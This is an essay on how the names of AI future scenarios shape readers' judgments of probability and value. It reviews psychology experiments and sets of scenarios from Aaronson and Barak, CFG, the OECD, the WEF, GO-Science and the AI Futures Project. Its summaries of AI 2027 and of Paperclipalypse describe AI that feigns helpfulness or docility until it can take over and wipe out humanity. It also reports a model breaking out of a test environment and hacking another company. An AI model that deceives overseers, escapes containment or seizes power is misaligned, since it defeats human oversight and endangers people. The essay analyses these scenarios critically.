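Adam Harris and Adam Corner reported in 2011 that people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a severe outcome than when it described a milder one. This severity effect seems to be nearly the reverse of desirability bias.

The two results are compatible. Losing a small bet is unpleasant, but it requires little action. With a flood or an epidemic, underestimating the danger usually does more harm than overestimating it, so a careful reader may lean towards the higher number. Rudner similarly demanded stronger evidence about a poisonous drug than about a belt buckle, but here the stakes affect the estimate itself, which they shouldn't. A person can pack an umbrella for a 20% chance of rain without raising her estimate to 40%.

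The effect of the word "dystopia" on a reader's probability estimates is therefore hard to predict. To use invented numbers, if a report calls a dystopia "unlikely", a reader who finds the idea too unpleasant to take seriously may read this as 5%, while one who finds it alarming may read it as 25%. Writing "10%" removes this ambiguity, though readers may still disbelieve the number.

### Good news about benefits lowers judged risk

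A label might also change how good a future seems, including aspects that the label doesn't mention. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) studied something similar in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. Dangerous activities that survive tend to be useful, since people would ban those that did no good. Yet people who consider a technology very beneficial usually also consider it safe. To explain this, Finucane and colleagues proposed that people judge both benefit and safety from a general good or bad feeling about the technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

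Their first experiment used time pressure, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feelings. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and bicycles. About half had to answer each question within roughly five seconds. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who rated its benefits higher also rated its risks lower. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it.

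In the second experiment, students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each of four groups read either that the benefits were high, that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low. (The paper reports 213 students, but its four groups add up to 219.) The text on the low risks of nuclear power described its safety record and regulation. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their average rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text contained no information about benefits. Similarly, reading that benefits were high lowered students' ratings of risk.

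The averages include many failed attempts. Each student read three texts, for a total of 657 attempts to change a rating. Half of the attempts moved the rating the text was about in the intended direction, a third left it unchanged, and 16% moved it in the opposite direction. When a text worked, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the wrong way 23% of the time. Both ratings moved as predicted in fewer than a quarter of all attempts.

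Still, the basic pattern seems real. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two well-powered studies and a stricter analysis, again found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and judged benefits for the three technologies. It reports the original correlation as −0.74, with an interval from −0.92 to −0.30, so the first study left the strength of the relationship very uncertain.

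If a scenario of rapid progress under a few firms is labelled "optimistic", readers may underrate its dangers by the same process. But the students read a whole paragraph of reasons, and half the time even that didn't change the rating it addressed. A single word at the top of a page presumably has less effect, unless readers trust the author a great deal.

The students also rated risk instead of giving probabilities. A lower rating in answer to "How risky is nuclear power?" could mean that a student thought an accident was less likely, expected it to kill fewer people, or just felt better about nuclear power. The experiments are therefore better evidence that good news changes people's overall evaluation of a technology than that it changes the probability they assign to any particular outcome.

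### Which scenarios people take seriously

People can also neglect a scenario without judging its probability. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) asked students about a college assignment due within three weeks. Each student wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario of how the work would go. The students then said when they would finish if the scenario came true, and when they really expected to finish. The first experiment had usable data from 78 participants.

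Students who wrote a best-case scenario would finish 2.4 days before the deadline if it came true, and those who wrote a worst-case scenario would finish 0.7 days after it. But their actual predictions hardly differed, averaging 1.5 days early after a best case, 1.4 after a worst case and 1.1 after a realistic one, and these differences weren't statistically significant. Describing in detail how a computer might crash and lose all their data didn't lead students to plan for a later finish. None of them expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth of those the researchers could later reach had missed it.

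The students had some reason to disregard their worst cases, which they rated 4.2 out of 10 for plausibility, against 7.4 for best cases and 8.6 for realistic ones. Outside raters also found the worst cases less plausible, though by a smaller margin. But the worst cases were no further from the actual finishing times than the best cases were. When the researchers varied the scenarios' plausibility in a later experiment, optimistic scenarios had more influence when they were more plausible, but pessimistic scenarios had little influence however plausible they were. People did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting when somebody else would finish, which suggests that the students' hopes for themselves led them to disregard such scenarios.

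People who write AI scenarios may be in the students' position if they work at the companies they write about. Most readers are more like the outside observers and may be better at taking a bad scenario seriously.

People with no personal stake in an outcome can neglect good scenarios as easily as bad ones. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students in Turkey graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets. The researchers generated the demand figures to vary randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast for the next week was 125. One group saw only the graphs. The other two groups also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other.

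Students who had only the graphs missed 125 by 16.9 units on average. Those who also had scenarios missed it by about 24, whether the wording was mild or strong. A commercial forecasting program, working from the graphs alone, missed by 10.7. The scenarios made students overreact more to the last point on the graph, rather than forecast systematically too high or too low. On the less erratic graphs, when demand in the last week was 10 units above average, students without scenarios forecast about 8 units too high and those with scenarios about 16, according to the fitted model. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest movement and discounted the other. Students still rated the scenarios' usefulness above 4 out of 5.

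Something similar could easily happen with AI scenarios. Readers may remember only the rapid-progress scenario after a month of impressive results, or only the plateau scenario after a disappointing product launch, whether or not they like the future it describes.

However, the experiment's design put scenarios at somewhat of a disadvantage. Because demand was random, the stories about a popular phone or a dispute with a supplier contained no useful information, and students who paid attention to them were likely to do worse. Outside the experiment, a dispute with a supplier would be worth knowing about. The stories also included direct claims about likelihood. One strong version said that "we strongly expect even higher demand", which is closer to a forecast than to a scenario.

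Most importantly for labels, the students saw the titles "Scenario A" and "Scenario B". Like the numbers used in Hawaii, these titles didn't rank the scenarios, so the effect must have come from the content. In the assignment experiment, "best case" and "worst case" stood for different instructions, and the students wrote different stories in response, so that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a name either.

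Presenting scenarios in opposed pairs also affects forecasts. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. The opposite scenario is logically irrelevant because it describes a different world. A future with moderate economic growth may thus seem richer when presented next to a depression, without seeming more or less likely.

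Attention can also change judged probabilities. Newby-Clark and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who imagined or explained an event became more convinced that it would happen. If the title "best case" leads readers to picture one story in detail, they may judge it more likely because they pictured it, which would look just like wishful thinking.

### Changing only the label

All these experiments changed something besides a scenario's name, such as a prize, a paragraph of information or the story itself. A direct test would give every reader the same four AI futures and change only one title. The future with rapid progress and a few firms in control is a good candidate, because people disagree about whether it would be good. Human extinction would not work, because readers would not accept it as a best case. Readers would be randomly divided into three equal groups, which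 would see the rapid-progress future titled "Best case", "Worst case" or "Rapid progress, few firms". The other three futures would have the same descriptive titles for all readers.

The researchers would then need a separate measure for each effect:

- Probability: the chance that five or fewer companies will control 90% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2035. A defined event ensures that everyone is judging the same thing.
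- Value: how good the future would be for people in the reader's own country over the following twenty years, from 0 to 10.
- Attention: how long the reader keeps each future open on the screen, and which of the four they can describe the next day.

Researchers could also ask readers how they would divide a planning budget among the four futures. This is closer to what governments do, but the question should come last because the answer would mix all three effects. Researchers should randomize the order of the probability and value questions, in case answering one influences the other.

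"Best case" creates a special problem because in everyday use it also suggests that things are unlikely to go better. A reader who lowers the probability after seeing it may be interpreting the author sensibly. To test this, half the readers in each group could also see a sentence saying that the authors give the event a 15% chance. If the label changes readers' estimates only when that sentence is missing, they are probably using it as a clue to what the authors think. That explanation becomes much less convincing if the label still has an effect when the number is given.

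The researchers should also ask about readers' priorities a week in advance. If newcomers are more willing than campaigners to accept a label's ranking, the title should change the newcomers' value ratings more. Some campaigners might react against "Best case" and rate that future lower than they otherwise would.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than those on assignments and phones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between two titles at the 5% significance level, it would need about 390 readers per title, or nearly 1,200 in all. Comparing newcomers with campaigners, or readers who saw the 15% with those who didn't, would take more readers. If the titles did not change the average estimate, and estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 390 readers per title would be enough to rule out an effect of more than about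 3 points in either direction.

Professional AI forecasters would be harder to test because there are few of them. Each could judge several sets of futures with different titles, which would reduce the number needed. But forecasters who saw the title "Best case" on different kinds of futures would soon guess the experiment's purpose, and would probably judge more carefully than they would when reading an ordinary report.

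## How AI scenario sets name their futures

A reader can check whether a scenario's name describes a feature of the future or ranks that future, and if it ranks, by whose standard. The names in six recent sets of AI scenarios differ considerably on both points. None of the sets assigns probabilities, so readers have only the names and stories to judge the scenarios by.

### Five worlds sorted by outcome

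In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard certain mathematical problems turn out to be. Two other theoretical computer scientists, Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), did the same for AI:

- AI-Fizzle: AI runs out of steam fairly soon, a bit like nuclear power, and has limited effects, good or bad.
- Futurama: AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, but people still use it as a tool, and it does much more good than harm.
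- AI-Dystopia: a revolution of the same size brings mass surveillance, huge job losses and a tiny rich elite.
- Singularia: AI improves itself until it is like an alien civilisation, and it treats people as a benevolent god would.
- Paperclipalypse: equally powerful AI wipes people out, perhaps in pursuit of some odd goal like making paperclips.

Impagliazzo's worlds had whimsical names too, such as Algorithmica and Pessiland, but each corresponded to a precise mathematical conjecture. Three questions separate the AI worlds: whether AI fizzles, whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form if it doesn't, and whether the result is good or bad. The first two are about events, but the third requires a value judgment, and without it there would be only three worlds.

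Aaronson and Barak say that AI-Dystopia has similar technical assumptions to Futurama. The social facts differ, with AI reducing poverty in Futurama and entrenching inequality in AI-Dystopia, and a reader could check those facts without deciding what to call the result. But Aaronson and Barak grant that some people could call a future Futurama while others called the same future AI-Dystopia. People already disagree like this about the present, in which billions have escaped poverty but a great deal of inequality remains. A future with less poverty and more surveillance would fit both descriptions, and the set has no separate name for it.

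In the comments under the post, the physicist John Preskill asked where the world was in which we all become cyborgs. Aaronson replied that "Cyborgia" was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether you consider life as a cyborg "heaven, hell, or neither". He was half joking, but readers with different values would indeed assign the same events to different worlds in the set.

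Even the name Futurama doesn't sound positive to everyone. One commenter thought the Futurama universe was pretty awful if taken seriously, and added that AI-Dystopia might be worse than Paperclipalypse.

The first person to comment, who signed as "AI opinion haver", had AI-Fizzle as a favourite and Futurama in second place. This looks odd, because Singularia offers unlimited abundance. The commenter's explanation was that if AI can become far more capable than people, Paperclipalypse is likelier than Singularia. Suppose AI-Fizzle is worth 5 points, Singularia 10 and Paperclipalypse 0. Building very powerful AI then beats a fizzle only if the chance of ending up in Singularia is above 50%. Someone could therefore consider Singularia the best of the five worlds and still hope that AI fizzles. "Favourite" in this sense already includes a judgment about likelihood. (The commenter may also just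 not want to live under benevolent gods.)

Another commenter, Isaac Grosof, disagreed about where Singularia ends and Paperclipalypse begins. Aaronson and Barak separate the two by what happens to humans. Grosof would count a future as Singularia if some kind of beings have interesting, fulfilling and joyous lives, "whether those beings are human or not". If AIs replaced us and then flourished, that would be the worst case for Aaronson and Barak and the best case for Grosof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the paperclip example famous, wrote in the same thread that he meant paperclips to stand for outcomes that seem worthless even from the most broad-minded view of what has value, which presumably excludes a galaxy full of happy AIs. Most people would still call human extinction a catastrophe, but Grosof's comment shows that this view isn't quite universal.

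Daniel Paleka raised a more damaging objection, that the set classifies outcomes and so offers no "actionable information". Two worlds could differ in only one decision by one person and still get opposite names.

Aaronson and Barak discuss what governments should do in each world. To reach Futurama and avoid AI-Dystopia, they suggest antitrust and open-science rules that keep power from concentrating in a few companies or governments. This advice is reasonable, and it uses one name for a goal and the other for a danger. The advice for the other pair is much harder to follow. If we knew we were headed for Singularia, regulation would presumably be superfluous, while in Paperclipalypse anything short of a worldwide, militarily enforced ban might be futile. A government would have to know which world was coming before it could choose between doing nothing and imposing the ban. Aaronson and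 Barak also say that the AIs in Paperclipalypse might pretend to be docile tools, as in Futurama, until the time was right to strike, so officials could easily mistake one world for another. Paleka is right, then, that the set is a poor tool for planning under uncertainty, but he doesn't acknowledge that it is better for saying what to aim for.

### Two endings for each scenario

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its five scenarios from causes instead of outcomes. CFG says its team listed 25 factors that could shape AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and eventually chose "descriptive, memorable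 names".

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) names its five scenarios Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. It places them on a chart by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, but says that neither dimension is precisely defined and that the positions are approximate. Still, neither axis has an end that everybody prefers. Plateau and Take-off describe speed, and Big AI describes concentration, though that phrase may remind readers of Big Tobacco. Arms Race is the least neutral name, but it also describes what governments are doing.

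The names of the five scenarios are mostly descriptive, but each scenario splits into two endings whose names again imply that one is better than the other. Plateau ends in either "A bright winter" or "Decentralised mayhem", Big AI in "The agent economy" or "Silicon blackmail", and Diplomacy in "Licensed Utopia" or "Unstable Pause".

Unlike Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the two endings of Plateau have clearly different technical facts. Both begin in 2027, when a fictional company, FrontierAI, trains a system with five times the computing power of any earlier public model. In "A bright winter", the system is only slightly better than its predecessors. AI stocks crash, prices stay low, and people get used to a technology that no longer changes every month. In "Decentralised mayhem", the new system is much more reliable. Four months later a rival releases a similar one with open weights, so anyone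 can download and modify it. By December somebody has removed its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. In CFG's notes on its estimates, the same training run brings limited returns in the first ending and stronger returns in the second.

This is an improvement on *Five Worlds of AI*, because a reader can see which event separates the good ending from the bad one. But the endings differ both in whether the training run works and in whether open models cause chaos. Isolating the effect of open release would require a third ending, in which the run works and the safeguards hold. CFG considered a future with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, and left it out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That is a fair reason for a limited set, but because of this selection, the scenarios are not evidence that capable open models usually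 end in mayhem. The IPCC made a similar choice in 2000, although it left out the worst climate futures rather than a better one, because they were less relevant to its subject.

The winter in that ending is also "bright" mainly for users, who get cheap tools and time to adapt, but not for the owners and staff of the well-known start-ups that lose their funding or the others that quietly close. "Mayhem" is harder to dispute, because ransomware cripples shops, logistics networks and local governments, and the only obvious winners are the hackers and the companies that sell cyber defence.

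### Two meanings of "progress"

Of these sets, the one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, has the most descriptive names. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) call their four scenarios Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The names describe how quickly the abilities of leading AI systems grow. For each scenario, they score AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, where 5 out of 5 is roughly human level. In Progress Stalls, the scores for 2030 are the same as for 2025.

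Neutral names are easier to find when scenarios cover so little. Those in the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* say a lot about what AI can do but hardly anything about who owns it or what happens to wages. Progress Accelerates could lead to a future as good as Singularia or as bad as Paperclipalypse. The OECD describes the paper as a baseline for analysing future developments and their impacts, so its users still have to do most of the judging.

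The word "progress" makes faster change sound better. Hobbs and colleagues compare the Progress Stalls scenario to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Few passengers consider this a failure of aviation, since flying kept getting cheaper and safer. "AI abilities level off" would describe the same scenario without suggesting that anything had broken down.

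The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the word differently. It arranges four scenarios for 2030 in a grid, by the pace of AI progress and by how many workers have the skills to use AI:

| | Few workers have AI skills | Most workers have AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | The Age of Displacement | Supercharged Progress |
| Incremental AI progress | Stalled Progress | Co-Pilot Economy |

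In Stalled Progress, AI keeps improving at the same incremental pace as in Co-Pilot Economy, but economic growth stalls, as does what the World Economic Forum calls societal progress, mainly because workers lack the skills. In the OECD's Progress Stalls, AI itself stops improving. An official reading both reports could easily take these for the same future, although they call for different policies. Training programmes might well fix the lack of skills, but they wouldn't remove a limit on what AI can do.

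Supercharged Progress is the clearest case in these sets of a ranking from one group's point of view. World output grows by nearly 10% a year and corporate profit margins rise significantly, but wages plummet in most sectors and jobs get worse in every sector and region. The Forum drew on the views of companies' chief strategy officers and other experts, and wrote the paper to help businesses prepare. A strategy officer may well see this future as progress. Executives don't seem to expect workers to share in the gains. In the Forum's survey of more than 10,000 executives, about 45% expected AI to raise profit margins and 12% expected it to raise wages.

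An electrician might reasonably prefer Stalled Progress because skilled trades become more valuable in it, even though living costs also rise. A call-centre worker would have less reason to prefer it, since routine work is automated and little new work replaces it.

Almost everybody prefers the skilled end of the skills axis, so the names on the right of the grid predictably sound better than those on the left. Supercharged Progress and Co-Pilot Economy are more useful to compare, because workers have the skills in both but AI advances at different speeds. In Co-Pilot Economy, growth is slower, but people keep making the important decisions and pay gaps narrow slightly among mid- and high-skilled workers. Naming the two scenarios "Fast AI, skilled workforce" and "Slow AI, skilled workforce" would let readers decide for themselves which is better.

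### Whom a slowdown disappoints

One of the five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is called "AI Disappoints". In it, AI improves more slowly than many people expected. The summary describes who is let down: "Investors are disappointed and looking for the next big development." They move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing, and many AI researchers despair because they think they could fix the remaining problems if they had the money. Ministers who had counted on AI to raise productivity have to find other ways to raise it.

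The same scenario has a good deal to recommend it. Most jobs are unaffected, misuse of AI is relatively limited, and safety researchers make several breakthroughs because they have time to. GO-Science scored all five scenarios from 1 to 5 on a number of features. These scores describe each future and don't rank it, but anyone with a value profile can use them to do so. Suppose one reader cares only about safety and global cooperation and simply adds those two scores together, while another does the same with AI's capability and how widely people use it:

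| Scenario | Safety plus cooperation | Capability plus use |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 2 | 7 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 6 | 7 |
| AI "Wild West" | 4 | 6 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 6 | 10 |
| AI Disappoints | 7 | 3 |

AI Disappoints comes first for one reader and last for the other. The title agrees with the second.

GO-Science also asked members of the public to discuss the scenarios, and they agreed with the first reader. Thirty-two people in three locations each took part in two workshops, and they preferred AI Disappoints. One participant said that the other scenarios were gloomier, and that in this one "society is still here, and jobs are still here". The main risk participants saw in it was wasted money, which some were happy to accept.

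The 32 participants liked "AI Disappoints" best of the five scenarios, despite its gloomy title, but they are too few to represent the country and their choice was restricted. GO-Science had deliberately left out any largely favourable future so that policymakers would have problems to solve, and the facilitators told participants this. Participants could therefore prefer a slowdown to four rather alarming alternatives and still want something better. Some did hope for more capable AI later, once it was safe. The workshops also didn't compare different titles, so they can't show whether "AI Disappoints" put anybody off.

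In June 2026 GO-Science replaced AI Disappoints with a scenario called Slow Burn. The new name is better because it describes a pace instead of investors' disappointment. But GO-Science gave a different reason for the change, which was that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint" because companies could find new uses for existing systems even if the most advanced abilities took longer to arrive. That is a judgment about likelihood, although the report puts the likelihood of its scenarios outside its scope. GO-Science also treats disappointment as something AI does, when it depends just as much on what people had expected.

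The other sets have their own versions of a slowdown, and their names give noticeably different impressions of it:

| Scenario | What slows or stops | What the name suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle (Aaronson and Barak) | AI's abilities, or their value for money | A let-down, compared with expectations in 2023 |
| A bright winter (CFG) | AI's abilities and investment in them | Good news, mainly for users |
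| AI Disappoints (GO-Science) | AI's abilities and businesses' use of them | Bad news, mainly for investors |
| Slow Burn (GO-Science) | The growth of AI's abilities, after 2028 | A slow pace, with little ranking |
| Progress Stalls (Hobbs and colleagues) | AI's abilities, soon after 2025 | A halt, and faintly a failure |
| Stalled Progress (World Economic Forum) | Growth and social progress, while AI improves | Bad news for almost everyone |

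CFG's "A bright winter" and GO-Science's "AI Disappoints" are the most revealing pair of names. In both scenarios, AI falls short of what its developers promised, investors pull out, start-ups fail and everyday life carries on. The details differ, but not enough to explain why one name is cheerful and the other glum. CFG chose its name from the viewpoint of people who use AI, while GO-Science took the viewpoint of people who had bet on it.

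### A plateau is now less likely, and no less desirable

AI has not slowed down as several of these scenarios described. CFG's 2025 scenario Plateau has progress flattening by late 2026. In Progress Stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 can complete software tasks that take a human expert about 4 hours, with a 50% success rate. Hobbs and colleagues got this figure by assuming that AI would double its 2025 level and then stop improving. According to GO-Science, the evaluation group METR put the actual figure at 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD published its scenarios. That was up from about 4 minutes in March 2024, which means it doubled roughly every three months. AI has kept improving quickly since then. A plateau at the 2025 level is no longer possible unless people deliberately give up capabilities they have already built.

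A later plateau could still happen. Suppose a forecaster in mid-2025 gave a 30% chance to a plateau by the end of 2026, 20% to one between then and 2030, and 50% to none before 2030. The first possibility did not happen. If she has learned nothing else, the chance of a plateau before 2030 is now 20 out of the remaining 70, or about 29%, down from 50%. She has probably also learned from the speed of progress in 2026, which is some evidence against a slowdown soon, so her estimate should perhaps be lower still.

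None of this shows whether a plateau would be good. In the earlier example of four futures, the self-government group can still rate a plateau 8 out of 10, and the growth group can still rate it 3. But both groups may want to change their plans. The self-government group might stop waiting for AI to slow down by itself and start working for the treaty, its second choice.

The scores might change if people learned more about what a plateau would leave out. Stopping at older systems looks worse to patients if new ones find treatments that the older ones couldn't, but it looks better to people who defend computer networks if the new systems are also much better at breaking into them.

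The meaning of "plateau" has also changed. In AI Disappoints, the AI of 2030 struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close human oversight. In Slow Burn, where progress slows only after 2028, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. People who liked the first future might not like the second. The 32 workshop participants never saw Slow Burn, so they might want to score it afresh.

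The commenter who chose AI-Fizzle in 2023 is now much less likely to get it. That is bad news by the commenter's own standard, but it doesn't show that the standard was flawed.

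## Prediction, hope and recommendation in AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project has published two long scenarios. Unlike the teams behind the sets of named futures, its members have put probabilities on some of what they describe. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, is mainly a forecast, but it includes an ending that the group wrote because it was hopeful. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, is a recommendation that also contains a good deal of forecasting. As a result, readers have had trouble telling what the group expects from what it wants.

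### A forecast with a hopeful branch

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They scrapped it and started again many times, and say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They finished the "race" ending first, then added a "slowdown" branch from roughly the same premises to show "a more hopeful way things could end".

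The endings split in late 2027, when researchers at OpenBrain find evidence that their best AI is working against them. In the race ending, the committee of executives and officials that oversees the project continues because it fears losing its lead over China. The AI builds its successor to be loyal to it, and the successor acts helpful until people have given it enough factories and robots to manage without human help. In 2030 AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons.

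In the slowdown ending, the committee stops using the suspect AI, brings in outside experts and builds a system whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and becomes very rich. But the committee controls the new superintelligence, so a few people have more power than any government has ever had.

The *AI 2027* website calls the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal. That goal fits the race ending, which the group reached by asking what was likely. It fits the slowdown ending less well, because the group wanted that branch to end better. The group could still try to make each step as realistic as possible, but the branch's existence is not evidence that it is likely. A reader who sees two endings may well give each about a 50% chance, as users of climate scenarios did when they calculated probabilities by counting scenarios.

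Even the race ending is a rather weak forecast. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and both endings come after it. The group has run more than 30 role-playing exercises that start from that month. The AI followed human intentions in some of them but not in others, and a few ended in a world war.

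Choosing the most likely next step every time also produces a story with too few surprises. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the AI safety research institute MIRI, Max Harms argues that unexpected events such as wars and new regulations can delay AI by more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up. The single most likely story can therefore be faster than the median forecast. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing and 2028 by the time it published.

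### One ending, called hopeful and then oligarchy

Harms considers the race ending the only realistic one. He writes that the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". He concedes that the group never meant it to be realistic, and he has nothing against hope, having written something similar himself. But he wants people to know that the slowdown is "an exercise in hope".

That complaint is about likelihood, and *AI 2027* only partly addresses it. It describes its second ending as "more hopeful", which means that the ending is better than the first but leaves unclear whether there is any reason to expect it.

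Readers have also disagreed about how good the slowdown ending is. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares it to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football, and says the group wrote a good outcome to show that one was possible in theory. The 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, summarises the two endings as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power". Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, now calls them "oligarchy or extinction" in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026).

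The events in the slowdown ending have not changed since 2025. Calling it "more hopeful" compares it with extinction, while calling it an "oligarchy" judges how people would live in it. Both descriptions are fair, since the better of two endings can still be bad. But someone who remembers the slowdown only as "the good ending" could easily think the group wants a small committee to run the world.

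Some summaries don't mention the slowdown. Semafor, a news site, describes the 2025 scenario as a prediction that "Humanity doesn't make it". This matches what the group thought most plausible, and it at least avoids presenting the slowdown, which was a hope, as half of the forecast.

### The plans behind the letters

The AI Futures Project subtitles its second scenario "The least bad plan we currently know of". This ranks the plan, but more carefully than "best case" would, because the group compares only the plans it knows about and admits that the chosen one is bad in some ways.

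Kokotajlo gave the standard, which the subtitle leaves out, on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal and policy publication. He listed, in order of priority, the problems the group wants to solve: losing control of AI, concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons. This list is close to a value profile, and critics can argue with its order.

In the scenario, AI dominates the US presidential election of 2028, and the winner chooses among five plans:

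| Plan | What the US government does | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence | As fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months, using up some of its lead over China | Slightly slower |
| B | Slows down and obstructs China, by anything from export controls to missile strikes | Slower again |
| A | Makes a deal with China for a slowdown that both can verify | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |
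| S | Makes a deal to shut advanced AI development down | Slowest |

The letters mislead if read as a ranking. Plan B here could mean sabotaging Chinese data centres, whereas in everyday English it is the fallback if Plan A fails. Plan S comes last alphabetically, but according to Mowshowitz the group has some sympathy for it. The longer names, such as "Fight China" for Plan B and "Burn the Lead" for Plan C, are much safer to use when briefing a minister.

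Under Plan A, the US and China track down nearly all the world's AI chips and put them in data centres that each side can inspect. Companies have to publish their research, which lets other firms and countries catch up. New data centres have kill switches, so that either government can destroy the extra computing power if the deal collapses. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts and use that AI to work on alignment.

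"Slowdown" is an odd word for a period in which the economy roughly doubles every year and, by 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. The rest live very comfortably on a government dividend. Someone who values paid work most might prefer Plan S, which freezes AI before it replaces most workers.

Alexander explains which parts of the story are wishes. The American government makes only good decisions because the group decided it would, while other countries act in their own interests, which sometimes means trying to thwart America. So America's choices are the recommendation and China's responses are the forecast. This is a good rule, and more scenario writers could use one like it.

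Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, who advised on the scenario, criticized it as an "optimistic forecast" in which readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

In AI 2040, the AIs start building superintelligence soon after gaining authority in 2040. Alexander says this timing is "just for narrative flow", and he thinks people should let the AIs take until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure it was safe. According to Mowshowitz, the group would also prefer a slower handover than the one it describes. Someone who sees only the title will probably assume that 2040 is the group's target or its best guess. Ngo suggested removing the later dates. Mowshowitz objects that critics would then have dismissed the story for having no dates. He is probably right,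 but the group could have explained the date in a sentence near the title.

### Wanted, unlikely and still dangerous

The group wants Plan A, doesn't expect it to happen, and thinks it could end in disaster even if it does.

Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that it is good to recommend "what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the plan, says that it isn't likely to happen but that something like it is worth pushing for.

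In figures from July 2026 reported by 80,000 Hours, the group puts the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan goes ahead. The summary compares that 15% risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone, which is about right, since one bullet in six chambers is a 17% risk.

A week later, the host of the Lawfare podcast said that Kokotajlo had raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D from 30% to 20%, and Kokotajlo didn't correct him. The cause was an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The other seven points must have gone to other plans or to something not on the list, which Kokotajlo says is incomplete. For example, the US could slow down alone and hope that China follows.

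These estimates would be hard to score because "something like it" has no clear boundary. For example, it is unclear whether a deal to inspect data centres would count if companies kept their research secret. Greenblatt thinks even a partial or badly executed version would do a lot of good, so the futures that count as "Plan A" may also differ a great deal in how good they are.

With Kokotajlo's figures, the chance that Plan A happens and avoids catastrophe is 0.18 × 0.85, or about 15%. The case for pursuing a plan with such low odds depends on what it would replace. Kokotajlo thinks that people would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race. Suppose, then, that a race has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. Each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A reduces the overall risk by 0.35 percentage points, so a campaign that moved ten points would reduce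 it by 3.5. Such a campaign would be well worth running, even though Plan A would probably still not happen.

Semafor compared the plan to "a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the group already agrees that the plan is unlikely. It would be stronger if campaigning for Plan A took time and political support away from something more achievable. Kokotajlo partly accepts this point. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, whereas in the scenario nothing very important happens until the two countries make a deal.

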